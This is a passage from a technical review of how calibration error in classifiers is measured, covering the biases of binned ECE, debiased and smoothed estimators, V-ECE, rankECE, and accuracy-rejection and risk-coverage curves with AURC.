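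The signed error can hide miscalibration because opposite gaps cancel. In the 100 predictions, the underconfident bin cancels part of the overconfidence, so the signed error is smaller in size than the ECE. It could even be zero for a badly calibrated model. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to adjusting Laya's confidence, gives a case in which the overall gap was only 0.027, although a single group of predictions contributed 0.057. Seligmann and colleagues report both the signed and unsigned errors, though they found the two close in size for most of their models, which were either overconfident or underconfident almost throughout.

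Berta and colleagues split the L1 error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which are 0.07 and 0.01 in the example. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the size of the signed error. The split also shows that temperature scaling can't reduce both parts at once here. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, so it would shrink the gaps at 0.95 and 0.75 but widen the one at 0.55.

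### A perfect value without information

A model that always predicts the class frequencies, such as 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes, is calibrated but uninformative. It is calibrated even under the stricter definition that tests the full vector of predicted probabilities.

Dataset shift does not expose this forecast either, unless the class frequencies change. The forecast doesn't depend on the image, so blur, fog and noise can't affect it, and its true calibration error would stay at zero at every severity. A useful classifier would almost certainly have a higher calibration error under the same shifts. The forecast's NLL of 2.30 and Brier score of 0.90 would also stay constant, but those are poor scores, equal to what pure guessing earns.

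Perfect calibration guarantees little about individual cases, even when a model uses its input. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give tomorrow a 60 percent and a 30 percent chance of rain, because they group the days differently. A disease model can likewise be calibrated over all patients but wrong for those with a particular medical history, if opposite errors for the other patients cancel out the difference.

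Another of their examples shows that the true calibration error can change abruptly. Suppose half of the cases are always positive and the other half always negative, and a model reports 0.5 for all of them. Its calibration error is zero. If it instead reports 0.51 for the positive cases and 0.49 for the negative ones, accuracy rises from 50 to 100 percent and the Brier score improves from 0.50 to 0.48. But the calibration error rises to 0.49, because every prediction made with 0.51 confidence is now right. Gopalan and Hu therefore favor measures that change gradually, such as smooth calibration error, which is small for both sets of predictions.

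### Why ECE is not a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule assigns a loss to one forecast and one outcome, but expected calibration error (ECE) can't score a single prediction because its formula uses the accuracy of a group. The more serious difference is that only the true probabilities minimize expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule, whereas a constant forecast of the base rate has a true calibration error of zero, just as the true probabilities do.

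On a finite sample, reporting the true probabilities can even give a worse ECE than reporting a constant. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If ECE groups only identical forecasts, a forecaster who reports each probability correctly has one forecast per group, because no number repeats. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least one third. Someone who always reports 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.004 on 10,000 cases. Binning reduces this advantage, but Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that it doesn't remove it.

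Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never raises the ECE on any sample. The 100 predictions above have an average confidence of 0.81. Replacing each of them with 0.81 would lower the ECE from 0.08 to 0.06, because the opposite gaps would cancel inside a single bin, even though the predictions would no longer distinguish between cases.

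A model with many classes can also have a low ECE while always being wrong, because ECE uses only the probability of the top class. Suppose a 1,000-class model always gives its highest probability, 0.002, to a wrong class and spreads the rest evenly. Its accuracy is 0 and its confidence is 0.002, so its ECE is 0.002, but its Brier score is close to 1. Chidambaram and Ge use a predictor of this kind to warn against computing the Brier score from the confidence alone, which would give 0.000004 in this example.

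Calibration measures without these incentives exist. Lu and colleagues square the total gap in each bin, change how the bins are weighted, and add a small penalty for wrong predictions, at most 1/N for N cases. Forecasting the true probabilities then minimizes the expected error. The constant forecast's score still approaches zero as the sample grows, as it must on any measure that approaches zero for calibrated models.

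### A trivial recalibration with the best ECE

Chidambaram and Ge applied this loophole to a real model by giving a vision transformer the same confidence on every ImageNet picture, a procedure they call mean replacement recalibration. Unlike the forecast of class frequencies, it doesn't change the predicted classes, so it can't be detected from accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) | NLL | Brier score |
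|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.1% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.5 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.2 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE could present mean replacement as the state of the art, but the method comes last on the Brier score, and temperature scaling is best on both proper scores. Better estimation of calibration error would not have revealed the problem, since the error was also 0.2 points with bins of equal size and with a smoothed estimator that uses no bins.

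Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that rely mainly or entirely on accuracy and ECE, including the main text of Guo and colleagues' study. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they want new work to also report a proper score and its corresponding calibration error, such as the Brier score with the squared L2 error.

They also propose a plot, the calibration-sharpness diagram, that shows both. A curve gives the accuracy at each level of confidence, as in the usual reliability diagram. The width of the band around it is the rest of the proper score at that confidence, so a wide band means that much of the loss there does not come from miscalibration. Another curve shows how often the model predicts with each level of confidence. For mean replacement, the diagram shows one well-calibrated point with a very wide band. The frequency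 curve is also useful for ordinary methods. For example, histogram binning looked poor near a confidence of 0.2 in the reliability diagram, but the model made almost no predictions there.

### The case for reporting it anyway

A calibration error of 0.08 means that the stated probabilities are off by 8 percentage points on average, whereas a Brier score of 0.3 can't be interpreted so directly. On badly corrupted images, even an ideal model has a high Brier score, but its true calibration error is still zero. Someone who wants to know whether predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time needs the calibration error, because the Brier score also depends on how well the model separates the classes. Nixon and colleagues add that networks trained on proper scores are often miscalibrated, so calibration needs to be checked even when the overall score is good.

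The calibration error also limits how much a user can lose by trusting the model. Gopalan and Hu show that, for decisions about a yes-or-no event with payoffs between 0 and 1, a person who treats the predictions as true probabilities loses on average at most twice the true L1 calibration error, compared with the best possible use of the same predictions. Suppose a model always reports 0.50 for an event that happens 55 percent of the time. A bettor who wins 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise has no reason to prefer either side, and may always bet against the event. That bettor wins 45 percent of the bets instead of 55, an average loss of 0.10 from a calibration error of 0.05. The loss is often much smaller, and in some cases it is only about the square of the error. The limit covers only the loss from misreading the predictions, so it is zero for a constant forecast of the true frequency,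 even where a more informative model would let the same person win far more often.

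## Bias in estimating calibration error

The 100 predictions in the earlier example had an ECE of 0.08. Another 100 predictions by the same model would give a different value, as would sorting the same 100 into different bins. Part of this variation is chance, which would average out over many test sets. The rest is bias, the difference between an estimator's average over test sets and the true calibration error.

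Sorting predictions into bins can bias expected calibration error (ECE) in two ways. Averaging within a bin lets overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel, which makes ECE too low. With few cases per bin, chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as miscalibration, which makes ECE too high. The upward bias is largest for well-calibrated models and depends on how confident they are, so it can distort comparisons under dataset shift.

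### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Nixon and colleagues construct an extreme example in which a model gives 450 cases a confidence of 0.52 and gets them all wrong, and gives another 550 cases a confidence of 0.58 and gets them all right. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 predictions fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.550, so the ECE is 0.003. Treating the two confidence values separately gives gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.52 and 0.42, which average 0.465 when weighted by number of cases.

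Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data binning can err only in this direction. ECE averages the gaps in a bin and then takes the absolute value, while the true L1 error takes the absolute values first:

$$\big|\,E[C - f(X) \mid \text{bin}]\,\big| \;\le\; E\big[\,|C - f(X)| \,\big|\, \text{bin}\big]$$

The binned error can be far smaller than the true calibration error. For any fixed set of bins and any model whose outputs vary continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, Kumar and colleagues construct a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the model's probability is far too low for half of the cases and far too high for the other half, so the errors cancel when averaged.

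When a network's outputs vary continuously, hardly any two cases have exactly the same confidence, so estimating the accuracy at one confidence requires using cases with similar confidence. This works only if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Nobody expects a real network's accuracy to change erratically, but data alone can't rule that out. Temperature scaling leaves the outputs continuous, so the problem remains after recalibration.

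Kumar and colleagues tested whether binning hides calibration error in VGG16, a network that classifies 64.3 percent of ImageNet images correctly. They recalibrated its confidence with a logistic curve on 20,000 validation images, used 5,000 more to choose the bins, and measured the L2 error on the remaining 25,000. The estimated error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice as high with finer bins. More bins also add noise, which raises the estimate, so hidden error may not explain the whole increase.

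One remedy is to fit a smooth recalibration curve, sort its outputs into bins and replace each output with the average of its bin. The model can then output only a limited number of probabilities, so averaging within a bin can't hide miscalibration. On CIFAR-10, with 100 bins per class and 1,000 cases for recalibration, the calibration error was 35 percent lower than with histogram binning. Histogram binning averages labels, which vary more than the values of a smooth curve. The coarser outputs lose some refinement, but the loss is small with many bins.

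### The noise floor

Now suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated and that a bin holds n predictions, all with a confidence of p. The number of correct predictions varies by chance, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The accuracy in the bin therefore has an average of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If n is not too small, its distribution is close to normal, and the absolute value of a normal variable centered on zero averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is

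$$E\,|\text{acc} - p| \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

These chance gaps can't cancel across bins because ECE takes the absolute value of each one. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an expected ECE above zero, which is its noise floor. The following values are calculated from the formula, assuming 15 bins with equal numbers of cases and about the same confidence for all predictions.

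| Test cases | Confidence 0.95 | Confidence 0.8 | Confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Quadrupling the number of cases halves the floor, while quadrupling the number of bins doubles it. A model that gives every case the same confidence therefore has a lower floor, because all cases fall into one bin. Chidambaram and Ge gave a vision transformer the same confidence on every image. For 40,000 images, the formula gives a floor of 0.0014, and they measured an ECE of 0.002. An equally well-calibrated model whose predictions fill 15 bins could have a floor nearly four times as high.

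The ECE floor for a real model is easy to simulate without assuming that every prediction has the same confidence. Each run keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each prediction as correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. The average over many runs is the ECE to expect if the model were perfectly calibrated.

### What shift does to the floor

Shift tends to lower confidence, which raises the ECE expected from even a perfectly calibrated network on a finite sample. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on both clean images and corrupted versions of them, with a confidence of about 0.95 on the clean images and 0.6 on the corrupted ones. Its expected ECE rises from 0.007 to 0.015 with 10,000 images at each severity level, and from 0.021 to 0.048 with 1,000. On a plot of ECE against severity, either rise looks like a loss of calibration.

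Two calibrated models can also have different expected ECEs on the same images. On 1,000 images, the expected ECE would be 0.021 for a calibrated single network with a confidence of 0.95 and 0.048 for a calibrated ensemble with a confidence of 0.6. A measured ECE of 0.04 is therefore strong evidence that the network is miscalibrated, but no evidence that the ensemble is.

The upward bias is smaller where the real gaps are large. Chance makes a large gap look bigger on some test sets and smaller on others, and these errors average out unless noise can reverse the sign of the gap. In a bin of 667 predictions with an accuracy of 0.6, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 0.019. On average, noise then adds 0.015 to the estimated gap if there is no real gap, 0.003 if the real gap is 0.019, and 0.0003 if it is 0.038.

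As a result, noise makes a calibrated model and a slightly miscalibrated one look more alike. Suppose an ensemble and a single network both have an accuracy of 0.6 in each of 15 bins on 1,000 shifted images. The ensemble is calibrated, and the network's confidence is 4 percentage points too high in every bin. Their true calibration errors are 0 and 0.04, but their expected ECEs are 0.048 and 0.058. If the sampling errors of the two models were independent, the ensemble would have the higher ECE on about a quarter of such test sets. The share would be lower if both models got mostly the same images right.

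Under severe shift, the real gaps are often far larger than noise of this size. For example, Lehmann and colleagues found gaps of 44 and 25 points under simulated cloud. Noise matters most under mild shift, with small test sets, and when comparing methods that are all nearly calibrated.

### Subtracting the noise

For the squared L2 error, the correction is simple. In a calibrated bin, the average squared gap is exactly p(1 − p)/n, and the bin's own accuracy provides an estimate of this quantity. Bröcker, and Ferro and Fricker, working on weather forecasts, proposed subtracting it in 2012. With n_m of the N cases in bin m, the debiased estimate is

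$$\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.80, and 74 are right. The squared gap is 0.0036. Subtracting the correction of 0.0019 gives a debiased value of 0.0017, which corresponds to a gap of 0.041 instead of 0.06. If 78 were right, the squared gap would be 0.0004 and the debiased value would be negative. Negative values balance the values that chance has made too high.

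Kumar and colleagues show that, to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its value, the ordinary estimator needs a number of cases proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to the square root of the number of bins. The debiased estimator needs fewer cases because subtracting the estimated bias leaves errors in the individual bins that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they partly cancel.

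The choice of estimator can determine which models look acceptable. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated a network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of output bins and looked for versions whose 90 percent upper confidence bound on calibration error was below 1.5 percent. A version with 100 bins met this limit under the debiased estimate, but only versions with up to 15 bins met it under the noisier ordinary estimate. Those versions had a 13 percent higher mean squared error, so a developer using the ordinary estimate would have rejected the better model.

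No exact formula is available for the bias in the L1 error behind ordinary ECE, so Kumar and colleagues approximate it by simulation. They draw new accuracies around the observed one in each bin, calculate how much the resulting ECE exceeds the original on average, and subtract that amount from the original. In resampling experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the corrected values were closer to the binned ECE of the full data, particularly with many bins or few cases. The correction removes only noise, so it does not reveal gaps that cancel within a bin.

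No correction can remove the L1 bias entirely. Berta and colleagues show this with a model that always reports 0.5 for an event whose true probability is θ, so that its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator based on n observed outcomes is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n, but |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5 and so is not a polynomial. An unbiased estimate exists for the squared error (θ − 0.5)² because it is a polynomial.

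### Testing estimators against a known error

The true calibration error of a real model is unknown, so researchers need artificial data to check the estimators. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, made their artificial data resemble the outputs of ten published networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each network they took these steps:

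1. They fitted a smooth distribution to the network's confidences.
2. They fitted a smooth curve for the accuracy at each level of confidence.
3. They computed the true L2 calibration error from the distribution and the curve.
4. They drew an artificial test set, taking confidences from the distribution and deciding by the curve's probabilities which predictions were right.
5. They applied each estimator to the test set and subtracted the true error. The average difference over 1,000 test sets is the estimator's bias.

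The simulations compared equal-width bins, which divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, with equal-mass bins, which contain equal numbers of cases. Equal-width bins are more common in practice, but equal-mass bins gave less bias with every binned estimator. The advantage was largest on the CIFAR datasets, where the networks are so confident that most predictions fall into the top equal-width bin.

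Noise in the squared error helps to explain the result. It adds about p(1 − p)/N for each occupied bin, however few of the N cases the bin contains. Equal-width binning uses many bins for the few uncertain predictions, where p(1 − p) is large, while equal-mass binning places most bins near a confidence of 1, where it is small. A nearly empty bin counts for less in the L1 error, so this explanation does not carry over directly. But in a later benchmark by Berta and colleagues, equal-mass bins also did better on the L1 error of two-class models, with a median estimate about 1.2 times the true error, compared with 1.3 times for equal-width bins.

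Roelofs and colleagues also propose the monotonic sweep, an estimator that chooses the number of bins itself. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin, then returns to the last number of bins without a fall. Accuracy should rise with confidence in the whole population, so a fall suggests that the bins have become too small and noisy. On the simulated networks, the average size of the sweep's bias was about 31 percent smaller than that of the debiased estimator, with equal-mass bins for both. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had the smaller bias. The better choice therefore depends on how well calibrated one expects the model to be.

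Roelofs and colleagues then asked whether the estimator affects practical choices. For each of the ten real networks, they used an estimator to choose among histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, and compared the choice with the one based on fitted curves. The choices matched for three networks with ordinary ECE and for seven with the sweep. Picking one of the three methods at random would also match for about three networks.

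These tests somewhat favor the sweep because all the fitted curves rise with confidence, as the method assumes. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for networks trained by maximum likelihood, assuming the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. That justification no longer applies under dataset shift. A corruption that makes some classes look like others can cause very confident errors, and accuracy may then fall as confidence rises. The sweep would stop early, and its few wide bins could hide this drop in accuracy.

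In their simulations, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, even with the sweep, using a test that wrongly flagged only 5 percent of calibrated models. With fewer than 500 cases, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. These figures are for confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, and estimates for a more confident model would be less noisy. Even so, miscalibration may be hard to detect under real-world shifts, where a new hospital may supply only a few hundred labeled cases.

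### Rankings that change with the bins

To examine how the choice of estimator affects rankings, Nixon and colleagues recalibrated one CIFAR-10 network with eight methods and ranked the results by 32 versions of calibration error. The versions differed in their bins and norm, and in whether they used all class probabilities or only the confidence, whether they treated each class separately, and whether they ignored very small probabilities. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one version.

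Much of this disagreement arises because calibration error averaged over classes is a different quantity from the calibration error of the confidence, not because of bias. But some pairs of versions estimate the same quantity with different bins. Switching from ordinary ECE to equal-mass bins, with everything else the same, moved temperature scaling from first to fifth in the ranking and isotonic regression from fifth to second.

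The number of bins also affects how recalibration methods rank. Nixon and colleagues ranked the methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.59 for versions with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins therefore give more stable rankings, but the order still changes considerably. The comparison covers only one network on one dataset.

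Thresholded adaptive calibration error, one of the measures that Nixon and colleagues propose, also requires choosing a threshold. It uses the probabilities of all classes, in equal-mass bins for each class. With many classes, most of these probabilities are close to zero and would fill nearly all the bins, so the measure ignores those below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. Adding a threshold of 0.01 moved isotonic regression from last to third in a ranking of eight methods, and temperature scaling from third to seventh. Ashukha and colleagues reported in 2020 that the measure's ranking of uncertainty methods, including ensembles, depends on both the number of bins and the threshold.

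### How many bins to use

The number of bins has to balance hidden gaps against noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive limits for both biases in two-class problems. They assume that the true frequency C changes by at most L times as much as the predicted probability. For M equal-width bins and N cases, the expected distance between ECE and the true L1 error is then at most

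$$\frac{1+L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\log 2}{N}}$$

The first term bounds the error from gaps that cancel, and it shrinks as the number of bins, M, grows. The second bounds the error from the finite sample, and it grows with M. Their sum is smallest when M is proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, N. The best number of bins therefore doubles when N grows eightfold, which also halves the bound on the total error. Futami and Fujisawa obtain the same rate for equal-mass bins.

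The result is more useful for deciding how the number of bins should grow with the number of cases than for choosing a specific number. With L = 1 and 10,000 cases, the bound is smallest at about 49 bins, where it guarantees only that ECE is within 0.12 of the true calibration error on average. With 15 bins, the bound is 0.18. These are worst-case limits, and with 15 bins the second term alone is three times the noise floor at a confidence of 0.6. In practice, L is also unknown, and dataset shift can change it.

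Futami and Fujisawa also note that an ordinary ECE can be above or below the true error, even on average. It tends to exceed the binned error of the whole population, but that binned error is never larger than the true error. A reported ECE of 0.03 could therefore be measured on a small test set for a model with a true error of 0.01, or come from a model with a true error of 0.05 whose gaps partly cancel within bins.

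### Smoothing instead of bins

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, does not require choosing a number of bins. For each prediction, it takes the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted probability, and spreads it over nearby probabilities with a bell-shaped weight. It then adds up the overlapping curves and averages the absolute height of the result. The method sets the width of the bell equal to the final error, so there is no width to tune. A model with a small error gets a narrow bell, which can pick up finer patterns.

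Smoothing does not remove the upward bias, because the estimator still takes the absolute value of noisy sums. In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, the median smooth ECE was about 1.4 times the true error. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, an estimator that smooths with a fixed type of kernel had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest for realistic ones.

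### Measuring what recalibration would remove

V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from the idea that miscalibration is the part of a loss that recalibration can remove. For a proper loss ℓ and all possible recalibration functions g,

$$\text{CE} = E[\ell(f(X), Y)] - \min_g E[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)]$$

The best g returns the true frequency C, so the difference is the calibration part of the loss (for the Brier score, the squared L2 error). No fixed proper loss gives the L1 error, but Berta and colleagues found that a loss which changes with the model's own prediction does. For a yes-or-no event, with Y equal to 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, the identity becomes

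$$\text{CE}_{L1} = \max_g E\big[\,\text{sign}\big(g(f(X)) - f(X)\big)\,\big(Y - f(X)\big)\big]$$

Among cases with the same predicted probability f(X), the outcome Y averages C, so Y − f(X) averages C − f(X). Multiplying Y − f(X) by +1 where the prediction is too low and by −1 where it is too high makes this average equal the absolute gap, |C − f(X)|. The recalibration function therefore only has to indicate whether each prediction is too high or too low, not by how much.

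V-ECE splits the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration function on four of them, and applies the formula to the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been held out once. The recalibration function starts with temperature scaling and corrects the result with a series of small decision trees. Noise in the outcomes can't influence the signs, because the signs come from a function fitted on other cases. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the signs are guesses and the expected estimate is zero.

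The remaining bias can only lower the expected estimate, because a recalibration function that gets the sign of a gap wrong turns a positive contribution into a negative one. Suppose the gaps in the earlier example of 100 predictions were the true ones, contributing 0.025, 0.045 and 0.010 to the L1 error. If the recalibration function got the sign wrong for the last group, V-ECE would average 0.06 instead of 0.08. The sign is hardest to determine for groups with small gaps, but mistakes there also lower the estimate the least.

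The guarantee holds on average, so an individual estimate can still be too high by chance. Estimates can also be negative, and Berta and colleagues replace these with zero. This always moves the estimate closer to the true error, but when the model is nearly calibrated, the average estimate can then slightly exceed the true error.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass models for tabular data, with test sets of about 900 to 10,000 cases. They used other data to fit a separate model, TabICLv2, to the relation between each classifier's predictions and the actual outcomes. They then treated this relation as the truth and drew new labels from it, which let them compute the true calibration error exactly. V-ECE was among the most accurate estimators for two-class models and the most accurate for multiclass models. Its median estimate was 84 percent of the true L1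 error for two-class models and about 70 percent for multiclass models. The only older estimator in the multiclass test, a kernel method, overestimated the error on at least 98 percent of the test sets.

The results were worse for squared errors, where the recalibration function has to match C itself and any inaccuracy lowers the estimate. V-ECE typically recovered less than half of the true squared error, though its absolute accuracy was still competitive because the squared errors were tiny.

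The two-class results are the relevant ones for ordinary ECE, because the top prediction is either right or wrong. The multiclass results concern calibration of the full probability vector. V-ECE fits its recalibration function on the test data, so it can be used on shifted data without assuming that they resemble the training data. However, the benchmark contains no images or deliberate shifts, so V-ECE's accuracy in those settings remains untested.

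### Comparing neighboring predictions

Another recent measure, rankECE, estimates the squared L2 calibration error without a recalibration function. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and takes the difference between outcome and prediction for each. It then multiplies each difference by the next one and averages the products.

If the model is calibrated, the differences between probability and outcome for two neighboring cases are independent and each averages zero. Their product therefore also averages zero, so noise adds no upward bias. If the model's probability is 0.1 too high throughout some range, the product averages 0.01 there, the squared gap. In Nixon and colleagues' example, nearly all neighbors have the same confidence and the same outcome, so RankECE would be about 0.22, the correct squared error, whereas ECE was 0.003.

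Using only pairs of neighbors makes the estimate more variable. For a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.6 and 10,000 cases, the average of the products has a calculated standard deviation of about 0.0024. That is about the squared error of a model whose confidence is off by 5 percentage points, so smaller errors are hard to tell from zero. The debiased estimator with 15 bins has a calculated standard deviation of only 0.00013 in the same case. It is the better choice if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, while rankECE is better if the gaps change sign many times within a bin.

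### The best estimate may not give the best ranking

Most papers use calibration error to compare models, and for that purpose an estimator's bias matters only if it differs between models. If every model's estimate is 0.02 too high, their ranking stays the same.

Berta and colleagues tested this by ranking the eight models for each dataset by estimated and by true calibration error. For the L1 error with two classes, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.73 for smooth ECE and 0.62 for V-ECE, even though V-ECE estimated the size of the error more accurately. A table in the paper's appendix gives these correlations as 0.78 and 0.66. With many classes, V-ECE ranked the models best, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with at most 0.73 for the other estimators.

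V-ECE's downward bias varies between models because it depends on how well the recalibration function works for each one. Setting negative estimates to zero also creates ties among the best-calibrated models. About one in six of the two-class L1 estimates was negative before this step. Smooth ECE is usually too high, but much of the excess tends to be common to models for the same dataset.

Dataset shift makes such a shared excess less likely because the noise floor then differs more between models and severity levels. Smooth ECE and ordinary ECE are therefore fairly safe for comparing several well-calibrated models at one severity level. Comparing results between severity levels, or comparing a calibrated ensemble with a slightly overconfident network, requires either simulating the noise floor for each model or using an estimator that has none.

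## Accuracy-rejection curves and the areas under them

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate a model is on the cases that remain after someone sets aside the ones it is least confident about. People often use classifiers this way, handling a certain share of the cases themselves and leaving the rest to the model. Unlike calibration error, the curve depends only on the order of the model's confidences, not their values.

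### Rejecting by share or by confidence

To draw an accuracy-rejection curve, one sorts the test cases by confidence, removes the least confident share, computes the accuracy on the rest, and repeats this for every share. The 100 predictions used earlier to compute ECE give three points on the curve:

| Share rejected | Cases kept | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 20% | 80 | 63 | 79% |
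| 50% | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Rejecting the first 20 cases raises accuracy only a little because the model is right on 60 percent of them, the same share as for the next 30. With an ideal ranking, accuracy would reach 100 percent once the rejected share equaled the error rate, here 25 percent. If confidence were unrelated to errors, accuracy would stay at about 75 percent throughout.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used an accuracy-confidence curve, which keeps every case whose confidence is above a fixed value. Suppose a second model makes the same 100 predictions, but with confidences of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 in place of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. At a cutoff of 0.7, the first model keeps 80 cases and gets 79 percent of them right, while the second keeps 50 and gets 90 percent right. The second looks better only because it keeps fewer cases. For this reason, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues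 (2020) object to the accuracy-confidence curve in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* and recommend the accuracy-rejection curve, which they credit to Nadeem and colleagues (2009). The two models in this example have identical accuracy-rejection curves.

The accuracy-confidence curve applies when someone fixes the cutoff in advance. A doctor who reviews every prediction with confidence below 0.9 will have more to review if dataset shift lowers the model's confidence. The rejection curve applies if the doctor can move the cutoff on the shifted data so that the share under review stays the same.

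### What recalibration can and cannot change

Recalibrating confidence with a strictly increasing function does not change the accuracy-rejection curve, because the order of the cases stays the same and so the same cases are rejected at every rejection rate.

With two classes, temperature scaling is such a function. If Δ is the gap between the two logits, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

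At any temperature T, a larger gap means a higher confidence, so the order never changes. With three or more classes, the confidence also depends on how the remaining logits are spread. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with two inputs:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
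| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the first case, both competing classes have logits one unit below the top class's, and both gain probability relative to it as the temperature rises. In the second, one competing class is already nearly level with the top class and has little left to gain. The confidence ranking of the two cases therefore reverses, and the first, previously the more confident, would be rejected before the second. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps require finely tuned logits and can improve the curve only slightly, which fits the small gains measured in earlier studies.

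The order is also guaranteed to stay the same only if every case goes through the same function. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) fits a separate temperature in each of five cross-validation rounds. Pooling the five sets of predictions mixes confidences from different temperatures, so the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas.

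Recalibration can make the curve worse if it gives different cases the same confidence. Histogram binning does this to all cases in a bin, which leaves their order to chance. Mean replacement, despite its near-perfect ECE, ties every case, so its expected accuracy stays at 85.1 percent however many cases one rejects. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification with rejection, averages over random orders within each tie so that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary order.

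Rounding can also create ties that go unnoticed. When Jaeger and colleagues ran a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with standard 32-bit numbers, rounding in the softmax affected 82 percent of the predictions, because many high confidences became exactly 1. With 64-bit numbers, the probability that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.86 to 0.95. Accuracy was 98.8 percent either way, and the difference between 0.99999999 and 1 would hardly affect a calibration error. Temperature scaling, applied before the softmax, also reduces the rounding, so it may improve a rejection curve for purely numerical reasons.

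### Selective risk, coverage and AURC

Many papers plot the same information as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A classifier that can decline to predict is called a selective classifier. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. For N cases sorted from most to least confident,

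$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident cases}}{k}$$

Lower is better. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is one minus AURC, so the two areas rank models identically.

An error counts at every coverage that includes it, and it counts most when few other cases share the denominator. The error at rank r adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

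With 10,000 cases, an error on the most confident case adds about 14 times as much to the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as an error in the middle of the ranking. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that each error in the whole population has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. The weight is 0.7 at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit. It averages 1 across all cases, so AURC equals the error rate if the ranking is random.

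A finite sample gives only an estimate of G. Zhou and colleagues find that the resulting weights are biased downward for the most confident cases, where they are also least precise. The error in AURC shrinks as the sample grows, but a small test set from a new hospital could give a poor estimate of the part of the curve that matters most to the total.

AURC depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. To isolate the ranking, Geifman and colleagues proposed excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of an ideal ranking that puts every error last. With an accuracy of a, the ideal ranking has no errors up to a coverage of a, and its AURC is

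$$\int_a^1 \frac{c-a}{c}\,dc = (1-a) + a\ln a$$

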